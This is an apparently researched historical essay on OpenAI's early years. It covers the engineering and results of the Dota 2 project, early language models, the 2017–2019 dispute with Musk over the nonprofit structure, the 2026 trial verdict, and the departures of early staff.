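1. **Get the game to start on a server.** Dota failed with an obscure error on rented machines. It started on Brockman's own desktop, but only with the monitor plugged in, so the team made the rented machines pretend to have monitors. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), they then wrote a layer that threw away most of the game's drawing commands, so that it could also run without a GPU.
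2. **Package it.** The game took up 17 gigabytes, and the lab's storage for packaged software accepted pieces of at most 5. Brockman wrote code to split the files and put them back together. He also automated the updates, because Valve kept changing the game and its software could stay offline for only two weeks.
3. **Write a bot by hand.** Rafał Józefowicz spent about three months on a bot that followed fixed rules. He had played only a few games of Dota but had watched more than 1,000 hours of it. His bot gave the team something to measure against, and writing it taught them what each game command really did.
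4. **Move that bot into Python**, the language of the lab's machine-learning code. Brockman renamed the files, disabled all the code and switched it back on one function at a time. He didn't need to understand the strategy. At the end he had a short list of the commands that Python had to be able to send to the game.
5. **Connect the two.** For this he wrote the server that controlled Dota from outside.

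The Dota environment behaved like any other Gym environment, so a researcher could start a game with one line of code. The work on Gym had helped people inside the lab too. Szymon Sidor, Jakub Pachocki and others could now build on the environment and mostly ignore how it worked.

While Sidor, a research scientist, was on holiday, Pachocki wrote a reinforcement-learning bot in a week or two, and it beat the one that had taken Józefowicz three months. Sidor said the team did almost no day-to-day work that most people would call machine-learning science, perhaps a few person-weeks in all. He thought the science that did matter was a few good bets, often about what not to try.

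### How Rapid scaled reinforcement learning

Pachocki and Sidor's main contribution was Rapid, a system that spread training over thousands of machines and overturned the lab's doubts about scaling reinforcement learning. Brockman recalled that the two increased Rapid's scale exponentially, about every two weeks, without reaching a limit.

In self-play, ordinary processors are suited to running the game and GPUs to adjusting the network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version, in which Rapid ran both jobs at the same time.

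- Many processors play games, mostly between copies of the newest network, with one game in five against an older version. They ask a separate group of GPUs which action to take at each step.
- About once a minute, each game sends off its latest stretch of play without waiting for the match to end.
- Up to 1,536 other GPUs each take a sample of this play and work out how the weights should change. They average their answers, and all of them make the same change.
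- After 32 changes they publish the new weights, and the machines playing the games pick them up.

At its largest, the training run for OpenAI Five, the lab's Dota 2 system, used 1,536 GPUs. Each GPU processed 120 samples of 16 steps per update, so a single update drew on 2,949,120 steps of play. The system learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, which Schulman and four OpenAI colleagues had published in 2017. The algorithm limits how much each update can change the network.

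The engineering affected how well the network learned as well as how fast. Early on, each machine finished its game before sending any data, so the data could be hours old when the GPUs used it, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. Even in the finished system, learning slowed a good deal when the data was eight versions behind the current network, a lag of only a few minutes in a run that lasted months. Training on each piece of play two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Berner and colleagues concluded that, early in training, the quality of the data mattered even more than the amount of computing.

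Adding machines sped up training, but less than proportionally. With eight times as much data per update, the program reached a given level about 2.5 times as fast. Each further speedup took disproportionately more computing power, which was worthwhile mainly because nobody could wait a year for a result.

In the five-against-five game, OpenAI's researchers also found that an existing method could handle long delays between a decision and its reward. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and a good decision may bring a reward only much later. The researchers got the method to plan further ahead by changing one number, the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. They raised it gradually from 0.998, at which a reward 46 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one, to 0.9997, at which a reward five minutes away does. OpenAI (2018) admitted that, like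 most of the field, it had expected at the start that such long delays would require fundamental advances, for example a high-level program that sets goals for a lower-level one.

### What the matches showed

| Date | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2017, one against one | Three current or former professionals | Won 3–0, 2–1 and 3–0 |
| 9 to 11 August 2017, one against one | Arteezy, SumaiL and Dendi, three stars of the game | Won 10–0, 6–0 and 2–0 |
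| June 2018, five against five | An amateur team and a semi-professional team | Won two of the first three games against each |
| 5 August 2018, five against five | Five former professionals | Won 2–1 |
| August 2018, The International | Professional teams | Lost both games |
| 13 April 2019, five against five | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |
| 18 to 21 April 2019, five against five | 3,193 public teams | Won 7,215 of 7,257 games |

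OpenAI's 2017 Dota 2 bot played well but had odd weaknesses. On a Monday, a professional named Pajkatt beat it by buying an early magic wand, an item that stores up healing, which the bot had not faced in training. The team added the purchase to its training games and worked through the night to insert the change into an experiment that was already running. By Wednesday, a new version was taking seemingly pointless damage at the start of each game, which turned out to be a way of luring opponents into attacking. The team used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game, and finished combining them twenty minutes before another professional, Arteezy, arrived.

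OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), published on the night of the Dendi match, called the bot undefeated against many top professionals. Five days later the company gave a fuller account, including Pajkatt's win and SumaiL's two wins out of three against an earlier version. It also described how members of the public had beaten the bot over the course of more than 1,000 games, for example by leading a long trail of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, thought the bot was awesome but answered "Maybe" to whether it was a step forward in machine learning. That was about right, since the methods were mostly known and the one-on-one game was simpler and left out teamwork.

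Jonathan Raiman, a member of the Dota 2 team, told Synced (2018) that after the one-against-one success the team began to think the full game might be possible with enough computers and the same algorithm. PCGamesN's *Dota 2 pros beaten 2-1 by an AI* reported that the bots' only loss in the August 2018 benchmark came after the audience had picked a line-up that favoured the humans. After the bots lost twice at The International later that month, many observers concluded that the approach had reached its limit.

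The win over OG in April 2019 proved them wrong, but the bots could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules chose their purchases. OpenAI also counted as wins 3,140 public games that humans had abandoned. Leaving those out lowers the bots' win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%. Berner and colleagues then trained a fresh network on the final set-up. It took about a fifth of the computing and beat the champion version in more than 98% of games, so most of the original computing had gone into finding out what to build.

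They kept that bill from being far larger with "surgery", a method they had improvised during the week of The International in 2017. When the game or the network changed, they altered the old weights to fit and continued training. They did this more than twenty times in ten months, and roughly estimated that starting afresh each time would have taken 40 months.

### What Dota did to the budget

Sutskever's emails to Musk from the summer of 2017, in OpenAI's collection, show the change in thinking. On 12 June he wrote that each Dota experiment used 1,000 or more processor cores to train only very small networks, and only for the one-against-one game. He said the full game would need fewer experiments, each at least ten times bigger, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

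On 12 July, in the same email as the hiring plan, he asked to grow from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He estimated that they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, which together equals roughly 60% of everything OpenAI spent in 2017. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough to build AGI. Musk replied that they should do what they needed to do, according to Brockman's notes of their meeting the next day.

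OpenAI learned from other labs' results, as well as from its own work on Dota, that it would need far more computing than it had imagined. In its 2024 timeline, OpenAI credits Dota with the discovery, but in the July email Sutskever relied at least as much on the other labs. Google had used about a hundred times the usual computing to design an image classifier automatically, and Facebook had trained a large image network on 256 GPUs at nearly 256 times the speed of one. Dota added measurements by OpenAI's own staff to what they had read about rivals' work.

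OpenAI ended up renting nearly all of its computing instead of buying 5,000 GPUs. The five-against-five program trained on Google's cloud, so OpenAI was paying its main rival for computing. On the night of the Dendi match, Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and serious talks about a for-profit company followed.

### The robot hand and the small language models

In a June 2017 update, Sutskever proposed training the robot hand in simulation and then running the trained network on the real hand. A simulation is never quite accurate, so both the robotics and Dota teams randomly varied its properties during training, which forced the network to cope with differences. Both teams also trained with Rapid. OpenAI did not show the hand solving a Rubik's cube, one of the tricks Sutskever had promised, until October 2019.

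Meanwhile a few people were training networks to predict text. In April 2017 Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever trained one on 82 million Amazon reviews to guess the next character. The training took a month on four GPUs, according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*. When they used the network to tell positive reviews from negative ones, they found that one of its 4,096 units already tracked that difference, though nobody had told the network which reviews were which. Brockman said on the Y Combinator podcast that the effect disappeared in a slightly smaller network, and he wondered what a bigger one would do.

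The next large step was GPT-1, in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and two colleagues trained a Transformer to predict text in general, then trained it briefly on particular tasks, such as answering questions. They reported large gains on tasks with little labelled data. Training took a month on eight GPUs, which OpenAI described as expensive compared with earlier work, when many researchers used one. In June, the Dota team was using 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores.

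### Did hiring engineers make the difference?

| Project | People credited | Largest training run reported | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 7 authors | None | The field's standard, now under other maintainers |
| Universe | 31 | Pong in an hour | OpenAI dropped it for Gym Retro |
| Dota 2 | 25 authors | 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months | Beat the world champions |
| Review model | 3 authors | One month on 4 GPUs | Led towards GPT-1 |
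| GPT-1 | 4 authors | One month on 8 GPUs | The first of the GPT models |

A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second.

The Dota project is the best evidence that the lab's unusual hiring worked. At least six of the paper's 25 authors had joined without research training in machine learning, among them Brockman, Christopher Berner and Filip Wolski. Money alone would not have been enough, because the project needed an environment to train in, and the experiments on stale data show that a badly built system would have wasted much of the computing.

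Universe counts against the stronger claim that engineers explain the results. It had a larger team and was well engineered, and at least nine of the people credited on it, including Brockman, Sidor and Jie Tang, are also authors of the Dota paper. Within a year, similar staff in the same building produced a failure with Universe and then a success with Dota. The choice of problem seems to explain the difference. Dota gave a program frequent rewards for small gains in health or gold, while Universe's browser tasks often gave no reward until the end.

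Pachocki and Sidor, who helped build Rapid, were Brockman's examples of staff who mixed software with machine learning. Their success suggests that such people mattered more than the ratio of researchers to engineers, though two people are a small sample.

Four researchers produced GPT-1, which turned out to be the lab's most important result of the period, on hardware that a university department could have afforded. They worked in a lab that by then believed in bigger models, and Sutskever was involved in both GPT-1 and the Dota project. But GPT-1 did not need Rapid or a team of 25, which makes it harder to argue that the lab owed its success to engineers.

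DeepMind reached a similar point at about the same time with AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft 2 at a professional level. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that simultaneous projects had matched or slightly exceeded the scale of their Dota work. It is unclear whether DeepMind employed the same proportion of engineers, but it must have had plenty of good ones, as must Google and Facebook to do the work that Sutskever cited in 2017. OpenAI's mix of people was therefore less distinctive than Brockman made it sound, but it was unusual for a charity of 50 to 100 people to keep up.

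For language models, the engineers' turn came later, when Tom Brown led the engineering of GPT-3.

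## Court testimony and former employees' statements: what the nonprofit structure did

By mid-2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded they needed far more computing power than donations were likely to pay for. They spent the next two months arguing about who would own and run a company that could fund it. A jury in Oakland, California, heard about that dispute in April and May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. The trial made public new evidence, including extracts from Brockman's private journal, a table of proposed shareholdings, and testimony from staff who had watched Musk leave.

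### Musk's two answers in November 2015

On 20 November 2015, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, whose first three directors would later elect two outsiders. Musk replied that the lab should be independent of Y Combinator, and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it. OpenAI opened its 2024 case against him with this reply, as proof that he had questioned the nonprofit from the start.

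In another email from the same month, a trial exhibit that Field summarised, Musk instead suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", the tax code's label for a charity. It would aim to eventually earn more than it spent, but any surplus would go into its reserves. He mentioned a great call with Brockman, and Brockman thanked him for a call on 22 November, so Musk had probably come round to a pure charity within a few days, and each side can quote him accurately.

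Musk was already thinking about control in October 2015, when Altman asked him to commit $100 million. He answered that governance was "critical" because he didn't want to pay for something that went in the wrong direction. Sutskever had the opposite worry. According to the *Live updates* of KTVU, a Bay Area television station, he texted that November that the work would become stressful and that, with Musk funding it, "it will be hard to stop".

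### A company with Musk in charge

The earliest surviving doubt about the structure after the launch also came from Musk. In December 2016, six months before Sutskever began asking him for more GPUs, Musk wrote to associates at Neuralink that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the lab lacked urgency.

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that the nonprofit structure had been right early on but might not be any longer. On 21 July, after Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI, Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a research nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date. At the trial Musk agreed that he had been open to a for-profit arm, after the judge pressed him for a yes or no.

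The founders fell out over the terms. Altman testified that Musk first wanted 90% of the shares and later came down, though never below a majority, while Brockman leaned toward an equal split. In September 2017 Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, sent him a table of the shares that Brockman and Sutskever were now proposing: 51.20% for Musk, 11.01% each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and about 16% for everyone else, with individual employees listed by name. Zilis had guessed a few weeks earlier that Brockman and Sutskever would each settle for a stake slightly more than a tenth the size of Musk's, but they were asking for more than a fifth.

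In an email on 13 September, Musk described a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected that to change quickly as the board grew to twelve and perhaps sixteen members. At sixteen, his four seats would be a quarter of the votes.

Musk's promise to give up control depended on his goodwill because of the rule for adding directors. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Once Musk had filled his four seats, he could have kept his majority for as long as two of his appointees voted with him. He may not have intended this, since any two of the other founders could have blocked his candidates too, and he wrote that he was "super tired" and that the plan seemed approximately right. On 15 September Birchall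 registered the new company for him as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

### The breakdown and Brockman's journal

Five days later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They offered Musk almost any personal concession, including their equity and job security, but would not accept a structure in which he could end up with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk had told them that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge, and they took this as a sign that he would not give up control later.

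Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He said they could either go and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", which Musk's lawyer presented to the jury as a promise.

Musk's lawyers used Brockman's journal to argue that he had wanted to get rich. In an August 2017 entry, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and mentioned $1 billion for himself. He testified that he had wanted fair compensation. He had pledged $100,000 to the charity in 2015 and never paid it, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI co-founder under fire in court over $30bn stake* (2026).

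Brockman's journal is better evidence of his feelings than his letters to Musk, because he had nothing to gain by flattering himself in it. In September he and Sutskever told Musk how much they wanted to work with him, and on New Year's Day 2018 Brockman wrote to him that "it's an honor to work alongside you". Brockman testified that he felt relief and some sadness when Musk left. The journal also shows a money motive, but Brockman and Sutskever had already disclosed it to Musk. In "Honest Thoughts", they told him that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected to his control sooner.

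The exhibits show how Musk used his donations more clearly than his testimony does. He testified that he had continued to fund OpenAI because of its commitment to stay a nonprofit. But his quarterly gifts had stopped in May 2017, and in late August, during the talks, he told Birchall to keep holding back the next one. After the September promises, he seems to have paid only for rent.

Zilis reported to Musk on 22 September that Brockman and Sutskever thought the lab could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations with a determined effort if it stayed a nonprofit. Altman saw a definite path to only tens of millions. He added that Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy director on OpenAI's board, was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might offer much more if the lab remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, which would have covered about two years at the lab's 2018 rate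 of spending, but nobody recorded a firm offer.

### Tesla, and the meeting where Musk said goodbye

According to OpenAI, Musk next proposed moving the lab into Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion and more to follow. Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI the previous summer, argued for the move in an email on 31 January 2018. He thought that building a product from scratch would distract OpenAI from research, that Tesla could be its "cash cow", and that no other partner could bring in money on Google's scale within a decade. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman testified that Musk meant to do the research in secret, and that he himself feared Tesla would absorb it into Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

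Brockman's reply to Musk that night is the clearest contemporary account of the nonprofit form's drawbacks. He wrote that the people he and Sutskever had been courting had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments", and that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. He wanted 100 staff by the end of 2018, 300 a year later and 900 by the end of 2020, and a charity could not easily hire at that pace against Google. In the same email he advised trying to stay a nonprofit, but he was writing to a donor who had demanded that.

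Musk told the staff he was leaving at a meeting in February 2018. OpenAI has described it as a friendly farewell at which he encouraged them to raise billions. Josh Achiam, an employee who was there, gave a different account at the trial. He thought Musk wanted to race to build AGI at Tesla because Musk feared someone else would build it first, and he told Musk in front of everyone that this was unsafe. He said Musk "snapped and called me a jackass". Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass, inscribed with a message telling him never to stop being one for safety.

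Achiam holds OpenAI shares worth more than $50 million and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Still, Brockman also recalled Musk dismissing safety work, saying it was pointless if the sheep cared about it and the wolves did not. The trophy story also fits what others have said about the lab, where an ordinary researcher could challenge the main donor and have a senior colleague celebrate it.

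### The Charter and the capped-profit company

By late March 2018 Altman was designing a way for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. On 2 April he sent Musk the draft of the OpenAI Charter, which stated that the lab's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed it to minimising conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

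The draft committed OpenAI to a purpose but not to a legal form. It did not contain the word "nonprofit", and it anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources". This allowed Altman and his colleagues to create a company and bind it to the Charter, which they did.

In August 2018 Altman sent Musk the terms for investors in OpenAI LP. The terms warned that the partnership might never make a profit and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Altman said he expected to take no equity himself. That December he told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. The charity's accounts showed almost no spare money, so he was probably counting money from the new investors.

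According to the announcement that Altman sent Musk on 6 March 2019, the nonprofit was the company's general partner, so its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, who could receive money but not direct the company. Their returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and the nonprofit owned anything above that. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The cap would therefore apply only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history, which its founders thought possible.

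| | Company under discussion in September 2017 | OpenAI LP, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Musk as chief executive, with four of the first seven board seats | The nonprofit's board |
| Founders' shares | Musk 51.20%; the other three 11.01% each | None for Musk or Altman |
| Staff | About 16%, shared out by name | Equity with a capped return |
| Investors' returns | No cap on record | Up to 100 times the money in the first round |

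Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Of the nonprofit's eight directors, Reid Hoffman was an investor, and Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. If all three held stakes, the board could meet the minority rule only if Altman had none, because a fourth stake would have brought the total to half. The rule also did not clearly cover Karnofsky, whose partner, Daniela Amodei, worked for OpenAI.

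Musk raised no objection and asked only that OpenAI state that he had no financial interest in the company. Altman later reminded him that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped-profit company and that he had turned it down.

### The two cases in court

Musk described OpenAI to the jury as a charity and said, "Without me, it would not exist." He said he didn't mind a for-profit arm as long as it served the nonprofit, but he complained that the company had taken most of the charity's value and made its leaders rich. He did not consider Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021 a breach. Asked why he had not sued earlier, he said that thinking someone might steal your car is not the same as someone stealing it.

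OpenAI argued that the charity had outgrown donations and that nobody had promised to keep it as it was. Brockman testified that he had never made such a commitment to Musk or seen anyone else make one. Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, had heard of no conditions on the gifts. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told the jury that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, provided he controlled it. She also valued the nonprofit's assets at roughly $200 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared this to the defense of a bank robber who takes a million dollars and says he left a hundred million behind, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

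Musk's claim about recruiting is half right. Brockman accepted that Musk's name had helped, but called him "very polarizing", attractive to some candidates and off-putting to others. Musk certainly worked hard at recruiting for OpenAI in 2015, but by 2017 he was hiring people away from it.

OpenAI's claim about compute is strong if the lab really needed billions of dollars, as Musk himself told OpenAI in December 2018. The claim is weaker if the lab needed only the hundreds of millions that Brockman and Sutskever had hoped to raise in 2017. Molo pointed out to Altman that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in a single year, but Stanford could ask a century of graduates for donations.

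Not all of the sworn testimony is reliable, and on some points documents from the time deserve more trust. According to a KTVU reporter's notes, Brockman answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI had open-sourced any technology while Musk was there. But OpenAI released the code for Gym and Universe in 2016, when Musk was co-chair. Either the notes shortened the exchange or Brockman was using "technology" in a very narrow sense. KTVU also reported Altman's testimony that he gave OpenAI more than $20 million in cash, but only his forgiven loan can be traced to him in the tax returns.

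### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. The time limit was two or three years, depending on the claim. The American Bazaar (2026) gave the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021, which implies counting back from the second half of 2024. For his claims to be in time, Musk had to have discovered the harm after those dates.

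Written records weakened Musk's case. He received the investors' terms in 2018 and the announcement in 2019, and in September 2020 he posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The jury concluded that he knew about the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

The Decoder (2026) confirmed from the verdict form that the jurors answered only questions about timing. They found Musk's claims late without deciding whether his gifts created a binding trust, whether Altman and Brockman had promised him anything, or whether the 2019 company broke such a promise.

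Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge thought he would struggle because the date by which he knew enough to sue is a question of fact. She said so much evidence supported the jury's answer that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", Fortune reported. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said successful appeals on this ground are very rare.

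### What the promise meant to staff

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief to the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI was then planning to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The brief, which Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed for them, is one of the few accounts of why people joined OpenAI that does not come from the people who recruited them. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. In The Decoder's summary, the nonprofit structure had been a critical condition of their involvement. They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul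 in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

The brief is evidence more about control than about charity. The twelve former employees worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, so at most a few of them knew the small lab. One who did was Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper of February 2019. Those who joined after March 2019 joined a company that had investors and paid its staff in equity. They relied on a promise that a nonprofit board would be able to overrule the investors, which is narrower than the promise Musk said he had paid for.

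The former employees were a self-selected group of critics, and one of them called Altman "a person of low integrity". But they had little to gain from siding with Musk, and any who had held OpenAI equity had some reason to want its value to rise.

OpenAI replied that the nonprofit's oversight would continue and that it needed the restructuring to raise money, according to Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Employees Back Musk's Lawsuit Against For-Profit Transition*, a machine-written summary. It completed the change that October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control, which on paper was what the former employees had asked for. But the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, and Molo told the jury that the foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants. The charity's 2015 certificate of incorporation had described something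 close to a grant-making foundation.

### Equity and a divided staff

In March 2019 most of OpenAI's employees moved to the new company, whose three main areas were capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit kept the Scholars and Fellows programmes and some policy work. Colleagues in the same building now had different employers, and only the company could offer its staff a share in its financial success.

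Equity changed who gained most financially from OpenAI. In 2018 the charity paid Brockman less than half of what it paid Jakub Pachocki. By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion, about 600 times the figure Achiam gave for his own. The new structure removed the limit that had kept the charity from rewarding its founders in proportion to the lab's success. It also made the Charter's promise to minimise conflicts of interest harder to keep, because almost everyone whose judgement the lab relied on now had money at stake.

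Employees signed agreements saying that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. Nobody seems to have tested this in the early years, when the shares had little value. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

### Where the early staff went

Only two of the nine people named at the launch, Brockman and Zaremba, were still at OpenAI at the end of 2024. The others left in waves that had different causes.

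| When | Who | Where they went | What seems to have driven it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Andrej Karpathy | Tesla | Musk recruited him |
| 2017 | Ian Goodfellow | Back to Google | Not known; he gave up a founder's package |
| 2017 | Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues | Their own robotics company | Probably the wish to build a business |
| 2018 | Durk Kingma | Google | Not known |
| 2020 to 2021 | The seven founders of Anthropic | Anthropic | Trust and direction |
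| 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded | His break with Altman |
| 2024 | John Schulman | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab | He wanted to concentrate on alignment |

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to offer employees as a reason to stay, which can explain some of the departures in 2017 and 2018, but not Karpathy's.

The departures to found Anthropic were a much bigger loss. At least five of its seven founders had joined OpenAI while it was still a small charity: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. The other two were Chris Olah, who had been at the 2015 dinner in Menlo Park, and the physicist Jared Kaplan. By the time the founders left, OpenAI could offer equity, so pay was less of an obstacle than in 2017.

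On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Dario Amodei denied that his group left OpenAI in protest at the 2019 company. He said it was false that they left because they disliked the Microsoft deal. He described a disagreement about how to build and sell powerful AI responsibly, and said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own with people he trusted. He runs a competitor, so he had reason to play down any objection to commercial AI in general. But his account fits what his group did next: they set up a company that sells its models.

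Distrust of Altman appears in the record from 2017 onwards, under whatever structure OpenAI had at the time. After Brockman and Sutskever questioned his judgement in "Honest Thoughts", Altman found them childish and took ten days away to decide whether he could trust them. In November 2023, Sutskever accused him of a pattern of lying, and the nonprofit board used its power to dismiss him, though he was back within days. The nonprofit structure let a board without a majority of shareholders act on this distrust, but did not cause it.

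Musk's grievance came more from the nonprofit structure. A founder who leaves an ordinary company keeps his shares, but Musk had only made donations, and after he turned down equity in 2019 he could pursue a claim on the company only through the courts. The charity's lack of owners also made the 2017 talks harder than an ordinary dispute between founders, because OpenAI's founders had to divide an entire company at once, when they thought it might end up controlling AGI.

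OpenAI would have faced the cost of compute under any structure, and the choices of those who left are good evidence for that part of its case. Musk founded xAI as a for-profit company, as Eddy reminded the jury. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Sutskever also started a company. Paul Christiano started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, when he left in 2021, but it studies the safety of AI systems and does not train large ones.
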